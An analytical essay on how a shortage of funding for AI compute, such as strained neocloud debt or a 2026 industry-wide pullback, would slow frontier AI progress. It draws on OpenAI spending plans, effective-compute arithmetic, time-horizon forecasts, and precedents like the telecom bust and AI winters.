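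Nscale, a neocloud that rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, increased its debt from $137 million to $5.5 billion between June and September and said it needed more cash. Nvidia had made $36 billion of commitments to support neoclouds. In November it lowered them to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds finding financing for their equipment. A neocloud that can't find financing may have to delay or drop a project.

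Richer companies could take over some of those projects. Microsoft, for example, is using fewer neocloud suppliers and building more of its own capacity. But Epoch AI lists Oracle and CoreWeave among the main companies that rent compute to OpenAI. If those suppliers can't borrow, OpenAI could lose future capacity even when it has plenty of cash.

### Did OpenAI cut its compute plans?

OpenAI's changing spending targets may not mean that its plans shrank for lack of money and then recovered. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion.

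| | Total, $ billion | Period | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,400 | 8 years | 175 |
| February 2026 | 600 | 2026–2030, assuming it starts in 2026 | 120 |
| July 2026 | 856 | 2026–2030 | 171 |

Most of the apparent fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion comes from comparing an eight-year total with one that runs only to 2030. OpenAI may not have cut its plans at all. According to Epoch AI, it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. If spending grew from there by the same percentage each year and totalled $1.4 trillion after eight years, OpenAI would spend only about $490 billion by 2030, less than the February target of $600 billion. If it spent the $1.4 trillion evenly, it would spend $875 billion by 2030, and the February target would be a cut of almost a third.

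The totals may also include different things. Altman counted commitments, the February target covered computing power, and the July figure covers both computing power and infrastructure. Stan warns that part of the increase from February to July may come from this change in definition.

OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn up to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even as its planned compute spending rose. Stan explains that partners are financing much of the construction. This reduces how much OpenAI has to raise now, but the plan depends more on how much companies such as Oracle can borrow.

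Even the larger plan implies that OpenAI's compute spending will grow more slowly than it has so far. That spending has been tripling each year, which is growth of 200%. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, it would have to grow by about 65% a year to total $856 billion by 2030, or about 45% a year to meet the $600 billion target. The larger plan would therefore cut spending growth by about two-thirds, even if investors provide everything OpenAI expects.

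### Why larger projects take longer

In an essay that used spending figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI predicted that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to finish. It estimated the lead time, the interval between planning a project and using the result, at different levels of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
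| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the length of a project. Investors don't know how much a larger model will earn, so few would pay for a thousandfold increase at once, when they could lose hundreds of billions of dollars if the returns disappointed. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next one, so the longer each project takes, the longer they wait to make that decision.

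The essay estimated that OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same delay. Suppose the first 2.2-fold increase takes a year. Each later one takes about four months longer than the one before, because 2.2-fold is about a third of the way to tenfold on a logarithmic scale:

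1.0 + 1.3 + 1.7 + 2.0 + 2.4 = 8.4 years

After five such increases, OpenAI has about $770 billion worth of compute. It reaches $1 trillion almost a year later, in late 2034.

xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have all the money, and better forecasts of what a model will earn could let investors commit sooner. Epoch AI accepted that the delay might be much smaller than its estimate, perhaps four months for each tenfold increase, but still expected compute growth to slow. It also noted that developers could keep growing their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

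The slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold in the essay, and Anthropic's even faster. One reason is that developers didn't wait for each project to pay off. Anthropic signed contracts for the end of the decade before it had earned an annual operating profit. Its leases with SpaceX, which it can end at short notice, are closer to the cautious steps the essay described.

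Because of these lead times, the data centres that opened in 2026 don't show that developers can pay for the next ones. If money became scarce in early 2027, rents and new orders could fall within weeks, but the number of chips in use might keep growing quickly until 2028.

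## If spending grew more slowly, how much would capability gains slow?

If a shortage of money slowed growth in the number of chips, developers would have to rely more on better chips and better methods. These would keep improving models even if spending stopped growing. How much progress slowed would depend mostly on whether researchers could keep finding better methods at the same rate without a fast-growing supply of compute.

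### Three sources of progress

Researchers often combine compute and methods into one quantity, effective compute. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, a developer that adopts it has, in effect, three times as much compute. Effective compute therefore grows by

growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × algorithmic progress.

Suppose that each year a developer triples its compute spending, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6 a year.

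Each tenfold increase in effective compute tends to bring a roughly similar gain in capability, so it makes sense to measure the pace on a logarithmic scale, where the separate growth factors can be added. In natural logarithms, growth in spending contributes 1.10 a year, growth in compute per dollar 0.34 and improvements in methods 1.10, for a total of 2.53.

If spending stops growing, its contribution of 1.10 drops to zero. The other two contributions add up to 1.44, so progress continues at 57% of its former pace if algorithms keep improving as fast as before. But compute grows only 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, which is 23% of its former pace on the logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, overall progress also falls to 23% of its former pace.

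A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 2.7 years at the original pace. With flat spending, it takes 4.8 years if methods keep improving at the same rate and 11.6 years if their improvement slows along with compute growth.

Flat spending is a harsh case. OpenAI has been tripling its compute spending each year, and its July 2026 plan implies growth of about 65% a year up to 2030. The table shows the pace of progress after a slowdown, as a share of the pace before it, for different rates of algorithmic progress:

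| Algorithmic progress per year | Spending grows 65% a year | Spending is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2×, unaffected | 72% | 48% |
| 3×, unaffected | 76% | 57% |
| 10×, unaffected | 84% | 71% |
| 50×, unaffected | 89% | 79% |
| Any rate, slowing in proportion to compute | 58% | 23% |

The figure for compute per dollar is uncertain too. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and its spending threefold, which implies that each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. Chip rents rose for most of 2026, so a developer renting at short notice probably gained less. A funding shortage would lower rents and let each developer rent more with the same money, but it wouldn't increase the total number of chips.

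### How fast do methods improve?

The rates in the table run from 2× to 50× a year, which is the 80% range for algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its best guess is 10×. These figures are informal judgements, and the published estimates behind them range from about 1.1× to 300×.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reach it, and see how quickly the compute they need falls. But developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and new models soon score near the maximum on any test, so each trend is based on only a few models. One of these trends showed an improvement of 30,000× a year.

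Researchers can use more data by fitting a statistical model to many AI models at once, but this requires stronger assumptions. Some of these studies assume that every developer's methods are equally good at any moment. According to Epoch AI, correcting that assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

Several estimates nevertheless fall close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency gains of 4× to 5× a year from comparisons with Meta's Llama models, with uncertainty ranges from 1× or 2× up to 10×. Amodei guessed about 4× in 2025. However, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such estimates agree partly by coincidence, because some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it. For example, distilling a large model into a small one lowers running costs even if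 training a new frontier model gets no cheaper.

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran small training experiments with older and newer model designs and datasets. The change in data accounted for more of the improvement than the change in model design. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, researchers could draw on far larger collections and train a separate program to pick out the most useful text.

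Better data also costs money. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. A developer short of cash might have to cut this spending as well as its chip orders, so a shortage of money could slow algorithmic progress in a way that a shortage of chips would not.

### A model in which methods depend on compute

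The most direct attempt to calculate the effect of a slowdown uses time horizons. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at a 50% success rate on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, noted that compute had also grown at a steady rate over those years. They connected the two trends in four steps:

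1. The time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute: *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*). *C* is the compute used for training, and *A* is the factor by which better methods multiply it.
2. Better methods come from experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. More experiments speed up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
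3. If *E* grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at the rate where the extra experiments just make up for the extra difficulty. At that point, the growth rate of *A* is λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.
4. Training and experiments each use a constant share of the developer's research compute, so *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of compute, where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

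If γ, λ and β are constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's growth rate, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.

The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β in one of their checks. With those values, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same, and almost eight times as long once AI developers have used the extra compute to improve their methods.

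The result depends on γ staying constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Much of this levelling off disappeared when they corrected for how each developer had divided its compute between model size and training data. But the test covered only two families, neither at the frontier.

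### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the same rate as in the last year of the forecast. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

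| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles twice a year for two years and then once a year. A milestone four doublings away still takes two years, but one ten doublings away takes eight years instead of five.

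If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results is real, each further gain in time horizon takes more compute than the last, so slower compute growth causes even longer delays. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

The main model leaves out researchers and treats compute as the only limit on developing better methods. In a separate check, the paper adds staff, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 90%, even if OpenAI's staff kept growing at the same rate.

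The full effect would take time to appear. Suppose algorithmic progress is running at 3× a year when compute stops growing, and that doubling the efficiency of methods makes each further percentage gain twice as hard (β = 1). After 11 months, progress would slow to 1.7× a year, which is half its original pace on a log scale. It would reach a quarter of its original pace almost three years after compute stopped growing. A developer that froze its compute for one year would therefore lose much less progress than the long-run formula implies.

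### What time horizons have done since

Time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, lists time horizons of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (released December 2024), six hours for GPT-5.2, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026). From o1 to Opus 4.6, time horizons increased 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. The seven-month trend would have produced only a fourfold increase.

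Compute didn't speed up nearly as much. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at almost the same rate. An 18-fold increase in 14 months is about 12-fold a year, but OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

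Methods can therefore improve faster for a while without a matching increase in compute. That is evidence against applying the model strictly from year to year, but weaker evidence about a long slowdown, because developers still had much more compute for experiments each year, even when they didn't use much more to train any one model. Some of the speed-up also probably came from training models to reason before they answer, which may have been a one-time gain.

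The faster growth also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 14 times Opus 4.6's time horizon. The time horizon would reach a month in spring 2027 if it kept doubling every three and a half months, or in spring 2028 at the older pace. According to Import AI, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, considered a time horizon of about 100 hours a reasonable expectation for the end of 2026. In the paper's projection, compute growth slows only around 2028, so one-month tasks at 50% success might arrive with little or no delay. The slowdown would mainly affect longer tasks and higher success rates.

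OpenAI's plans have changed since the paper too. If its spending grows by 65% a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, its compute will grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, compute doubles 60% as often as it does with fourfold growth. If the model is right, a doubling time of three and a half months would lengthen to about six, and a doubling time of seven months to almost 12.

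### Methods that work better at scale

The best evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute comes from experiments that retest past improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. In small models, all the improvements they tested together made training less than ten times more efficient.

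The researchers found most of the missing gain when they varied the amount of compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to a typical 2023 compute budget for a notable AI model, the researchers estimated that an early form of the Transformer would have a 352× advantage. The leading models used more compute than that.

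A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data added another 3.7×, and this gain also grew with scale. In logarithmic terms, the two changes together account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

A developer can appear to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. If it trains the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute, the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. This measured progress stops if the developer's compute stops growing.

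*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses an earlier version of these results. It estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at a fixed, fairly small amount. Almost all of the improvement in the fixed-compute case comes from the invention of the Transformer.

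In the worked example, if about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, progress continues at 40% of its former pace when spending is flat and at 67% when spending grows 65% a year. These figures are halfway between the results for the table's two assumptions, and they are more plausible than either extreme.

But the evidence for that half is thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used so little compute that the researchers had to extend their trends by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better data or the training that teaches models to reason. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems correctly before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured the effect well.

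Researchers may also be able to discover a method with little compute even if it is useful only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. But they knew what to look for, and a team testing hundreds of new ideas might discard one that looked unremarkable in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would therefore make such methods harder to find as well as to benefit from.

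Past progress may also be a poor guide to what is left to discover. Forethought suggests that each larger scale of compute may make new kinds of improvement possible. If so, a developer whose compute stopped growing in 2028 could spend years exploring methods that weren't worth trying in 2020, and progress could be faster than the fixed-compute estimate based on past data.

### What would a tenth of the compute do?

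A developer in serious financial trouble might lose chips it already uses, rather than just add new ones more slowly. Suppose two developers have equally good models and methods. One keeps its compute constant, while the other loses nine-tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, training and AI research assistants, and stays at that lower level.

The smaller developer still has its best model and can keep improving it, but each day of training now adds only a tenth as much. Better methods can make up for some of the loss. Assume that research goes 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, and that doubling the efficiency of methods makes each further improvement twice as hard to find. In the long run, the smaller developer then makes progress at a fifth of its rival's pace:

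- By the time it reaches any given level of capability, its methods are twice as efficient as its rival's were at that level. A tenth of the compute used twice as efficiently gives a fifth of the progress.
- Because its methods are already better, further improvements are twice as hard to find. Its research was already 2.5 times slower, so it is now five times slower.

More generally, if research goes *k* times slower and difficulty rises with the power β of efficiency, progress is slower by a factor of

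(*k* × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)).

If *k* is between 2.5 and 4 and β is between 0.5 and 2, the developer progresses about four to seven times more slowly. The slowdown factor is always between *k* and ten.

Simpler calculations can understate or overstate the slowdown. If capability is calculated as total past training compute multiplied by the quality of current methods, a tenfold cut hardly matters at first, because every new method improves all the training the developer has ever done without using any more compute. In reality, the developer has to use compute to put a new method into a model. Dividing all past compute by ten overstates the slowdown, because it implies that the developer's existing model would immediately get worse.

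The least certain input is *k*. No frontier developer has run its research on a tenth of its chips, so 2.5 is a guess. Researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, which would lessen the cut's effect. But some new methods require training a model from scratch, which would take the smaller developer ten times as long. The result could also change if AI systems were already doing most of the research, because fewer of them could run after the cut.

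A one-time loss of compute also does less lasting damage than a loss of compute growth. If the smaller developer's compute started growing fourfold a year again, it would regain its old level in about 20 months. The developer would then stay roughly 20 months behind a rival whose compute had kept growing fourfold a year.

### Why cheap followers don't settle the question

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about four months. Optimists sometimes argue that a large budget therefore can't matter much, since developers with far less money can keep up so closely.

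The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which also used more powerful chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. DeepSeek made up the difference with better methods, which is evidence that good research can replace a lot of compute at a given level of capability. But the methods that helped most work best at large scale, and the chip-hours don't include the experiments that led up to the final run.

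Matching a level of capability is also cheaper than reaching it first. A follower knows that the goal is possible, can read published research, and can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. This last method, called distillation, requires the leader's model to exist already. In an early demonstration cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger language model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

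If the leading developers slowed down, followers would soon have nothing better to copy. The gap between them might shrink from four months to two, but only because the frontier was moving more slowly. The small gap shows that one developer could lose its funding and still stay fairly close to its rivals, but not that the whole field could keep advancing on a smaller budget.

### Could AI do the research instead?

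Developers may be able to make up for slower compute growth by using AI to do more of their research. Some versions of the calculation give staff a lot of weight, and the check in the paper by Whitfill and colleagues gives them twice as much as compute in producing better methods. If compute grows 4.2× and staff 1.6× a year, methods improve 2.1× a year. With flat spending, that falls to 1.5×. If AI then tripled the effective amount of research labour each year, methods would improve 2.2× a year, slightly faster than before the slowdown.

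That calculation assumes labour can always replace compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the main objection, which is that AI research needs large experiments, and at some point more researchers can't speed it up without more chips. A thousand AI researchers sharing one cluster will spend much of their time waiting for results.

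*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI already contributes enough to AI research to sustain faster progress by itself. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. If compute and the number of researchers stay fixed, each one-point gain in the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive, or progress will slow as improvements become harder to find. Based on how much engineers at AI developers say AI helps them, the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

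So AI couldn't yet replace growing inputs, but it could partly make up for their loss. By those two figures, each point gained multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.09 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.95. After a ten-point gain, methods would improve at 59% of their original pace, compared with 25% without AI's help.

The 9% figure is rough, because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. The figure has also been rising. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) concludes that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck isn't overwhelming. If the figure passed 15% and stayed there, progress could speed up even with no growth in compute, and the argument that losses limit progress would be much weaker.

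*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, accounts for both slower growth in compute, which lowers its forecast of capabilities, and automated research, which raises it. In the model, automating coding helps less and less as a developer runs out of compute for experiments. Further acceleration has to come mainly from AI that is better at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In some simulations this is enough for progress to keep accelerating, while in others progress fizzles out until the developer gets more compute.

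AI could most plausibly replace spending through better research taste, meaning better judgment about which experiments to run, because developers would then learn more from each one. But a developer would have to build AI with that judgment before its money ran short. A developer that replaced its human researchers with AI would save on salaries but need more compute to run the AI.

Some forecasts of explosive growth also depend on spending. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors could lead to runaway growth within six years. Part of that growth comes from an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. If investors stopped funding AI before it had raised output much, the loop would be weaker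 when developers needed it to fund research.

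## What would a funding collapse do to frontier AI research?

In these calculations, money runs short gradually. A collapse would be more abrupt, and its effect on research would depend on how many developers it hit. Richer rivals can take over most of what a single failed developer leaves behind, but they would be cutting their own budgets if investors and lenders pulled back from the whole industry.

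| | One developer fails | Funding falls across the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Owners rent them to other developers | Existing chips keep running at lower rents, but builders order far fewer new ones |
| Staff | Rivals hire most of the researchers | Few developers are hiring, and some researchers leave the field |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A buyer or licensee keeps the models in use | Developers keep selling access to the models they have |
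| Contracts | Suppliers lose future payments and look for another customer | Many customers try to renegotiate at once |
| Research plans | Some projects move with their teams and others end | Developers postpone their largest training runs |

### When one developer fails

An American company that can't pay its debts can file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 and keep operating while it settles with its creditors. It can also reject contracts that neither side has finished carrying out. If OpenAI rejected a contract for chips due in 2029, the supplier could claim damages but would probably recover only part of them. Rejecting such contracts would shift much of the burden of future compute payments from the developer to its suppliers.

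If OpenAI went bankrupt, its models would probably stay in use. Their weights are easy to copy, and an October 2025 agreement lets Microsoft use them until 2032. The researchers could leave immediately, because California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many would leave before the bankruptcy, since much of their pay is in shares. The collapse would do the most damage to unfinished research, because a half-trained model is worth much less once the people who designed it no longer work together.

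Microsoft could probably afford to keep OpenAI going. Its free cash flow ran at about $74 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, more than the roughly $64 billion a year OpenAI expects to burn from 2028 to 2030. But covering OpenAI's losses would use up most of Microsoft's spare cash, so Microsoft might well keep ChatGPT and the best researchers and drop projects that duplicated its own.

### xAI's merger with SpaceX

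SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion. xAI was burning about $1 billion a month, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*, and had $5 billion of debt, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat To OpenAI, Anthropic*. But it had just raised $20 billion, enough for about 20 months at that burn rate, so it wasn't close to running out of money.

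The merger gave xAI the backing of a company that had stronger finances and planned to go public the same year. Mark Hackett, a market strategist at Nationwide Funds Group, told NDTV that investors would at first see the combined company as a space business more than an AI business. xAI could therefore raise money from people who wouldn't have bought shares in a chatbot maker.

Research continued after the merger. In March, Musk said that Grok had many problems and needed rebuilding from the ground up. PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi* reports that on 25 May, less than four months after the merger, Musk announced that a new Grok model had finished training. It was labelled "1.5T", presumably for 1.5 trillion parameters. Some of that work may have begun before the merger, so the date doesn't show whether research sped up.

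Spending sped up, and the AI division's capital spending averaged about $5.5 billion a month in the third quarter. The merger therefore helped expand the industry's compute, but not all of the new compute went to Grok, because SpaceX rents much of its computing capacity to other developers.

OpenAI couldn't easily copy this deal. Musk controlled both companies, so xAI didn't have to convince an independent buyer that it was worth $250 billion.

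### What happened to Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Three smaller developers gave up most of their frontier research in 2024. In each case, a large technology company hired the founders and other staff and paid to license the developer's technology, but the original company continued to exist.

| Developer | Buyer | Reported payment | What the departing team did | What the original company did |
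|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | about $650 million | Ran Microsoft's consumer AI and built new models | Sold AI software to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | about $330 million | Built AI agents for Amazon | Worked on agents for businesses |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | about $2.7 billion | Joined Google's work on Gemini | Kept its chatbots and relied more on other developers' models |

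Inflection hadn't run out of money. Less than a year earlier, it had raised $1.3 billion, and it had just released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Adept's case is more clearly about funding, because the company said that continuing to build its own large models would have required it to devote much of its attention to raising money.

The teams resumed their work at different speeds. Noam Shazeer, Character.AI's co-founder and one of the inventors of the Transformer, became a technical leader of Gemini, which Google was already developing. Amazon released Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser, nine months after it hired Adept's team. Microsoft took 17 months to release MAI-1-preview, its AI division's first large language model trained entirely in-house. Those 17 months are a poor measure of how long a takeover interrupts research, because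 Microsoft already had OpenAI's models and its contract with OpenAI restricted what it could build independently.

So most of the expertise survived, but the industry lost three independent attempts to build leading models. The harm from this loss is hard to measure. Two teams may duplicate each other's experiments, but they may also try different ideas, and competition between them can push both to spend more.

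OpenAI, which had about 3,500 employees in 2025, would be much harder to absorb than Inflection, which had about 70. The buyers were also financially stronger in 2024 than in the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon and Alphabet both spent more cash than their operations generated.

### Official warnings about AI debt

A fall in funding across the industry could leave no buyer with money to spare. In April 2026, the International Monetary Fund judged that the effect of a slowdown in AI investment on financial stability "appears modest currently". It considered hyperscalers and chip designers financially strong, and neoclouds and data-centre operators weaker but less important to the financial system.

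The IMF was more worried by October. Hyperscalers had issued 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024 (The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*). The IMF also examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. In these deals, investors, mainly hyperscalers, had put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue (Realtid's *IMF*). Those investors face the same double risk as Broadcom does with Anthropic.

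The Bank of England also became more concerned during the year. In July, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI borrowing was making it harder for governments and other businesses to raise money. By November, the Bank thought the sector's funding needs could push up interest rates worldwide. It put hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, 世界新聞網 reports. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) quotes the Bank describing the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

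Neither the IMF nor the Bank of England predicted a financial crisis. In the IMF's October stress test, banks as a whole had enough capital to withstand a downturn caused by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets, though weak banks held 22% of global banking assets, up from 18% in 2025 (MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*). The Bank of England estimated in July that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points (LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*, 2026).

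These figures measure damage to the economy rather than to research. A Morgan Stanley estimate, which the IMF reproduced in April, gives a better indication of the possible damage to research. Morgan Stanley expected $2.9 trillion of data-centre spending up to 2028, with $1.4 trillion from hyperscalers' own cash and the rest from lenders and other investors. If all the outside money disappeared and hyperscalers spent only their own share, investment would fall by 52%. The estimate dates from July 2025, before the companies raised their spending plans, so the share of outside money may be different now.

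The cause of a collapse would matter as much as its size. The IMF has described several possible triggers:

- War and inflation could raise borrowing costs. AI would be as useful as before, so developers could still pay for some research out of sales.
- AI might need less investment than companies expected, which the IMF said in October there was "growing evidence" for. Owners of expensive data centres would lose money, but research would become cheaper.
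- Competition could reduce profits even if AI made the economy more productive, a risk that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) raised in April. Customers would benefit, but developers would have less to spend on new models.
- AI might bring smaller economic gains than investors hoped. Developers could then lose revenue and outside funding together, which would be the worst case for research.

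### The telecommunications bust

The best-known precedent for a fall of about half is the telecommunications bust. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. US telephone and cable companies invested a little under $120 billion in 2000 and less than $60 billion in 2003. Their annual investment stayed below the 2000 peak for the next two decades.

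Most of the new fibre sat unused at first, with estimates from the time putting the share in use at about 5% or less. Global Crossing, which had borrowed billions of dollars to build an international network, went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The new owners of such networks could charge low prices because they hadn't paid the original construction costs. Traffic kept growing rapidly, and internet companies gradually used much of the spare fibre.

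But equipment makers cut research and staff. Lucent, which owned the research centre Bell Labs, went from more than 100,000 employees to about 35,000 by 2003. Internet users benefited from the cheap fibre, but network operators had little reason to buy faster equipment while they had fibre to spare. Around 2001, manufacturers were developing systems that sent 40 gigabits per second, but operators didn't adopt them widely until the second half of the decade.

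A similar cut would hurt AI less than the size of the fall suggests, because the industry would still be adding chips. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips sold in the latest year supply 60% of all AI computing power. Suppose spending on chips then halves and stays there, while each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year:

| Years after the cut | Total compute if growth continues | Total compute after the cut |
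|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 142 |
| 2 | 625 | 201 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 283 |

Compute would still grow by about 41% a year if no chips wore out. That is close to the growth rate in the earlier flat-spending example, where progress continued at 23% to 57% of its former pace.

Chips are a much worse asset than fibre to be left with after a bust. A fibre-optic cable can last for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, whereas upgrading a chip means replacing it. The IMF calculates that hyperscalers' accounts imply an average life of about seven years for their buildings and equipment, but it warns that advanced chips could become obsolete within two years.

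That two-year figure probably exaggerates how quickly chips would go out of use in a bust. Chips become obsolete mainly because better ones replace them, and far fewer replacements would arrive if spending collapsed. Existing chips are also mostly new. If sales stopped completely and chips lasted six years, about 94% of today's computing power would remain after three years. If chips lasted only three years, none would remain. The surplus could therefore support research for several years, but not for as long as spare fibre supported the internet.

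Demand may differ too. Much of the fibre went unused because there wasn't enough traffic to fill it. AI chips were scarce for most of 2026, and researchers can almost always use more compute, though they may not be able to pay for it.

### Earlier cuts to AI research

AI has lost funding before, in periods that researchers call AI winters. In 1973, a report by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council criticised the field's lack of progress. Britain then cut most of its support for AI research, which continued at only a few universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA moved money towards projects with clearer military uses.

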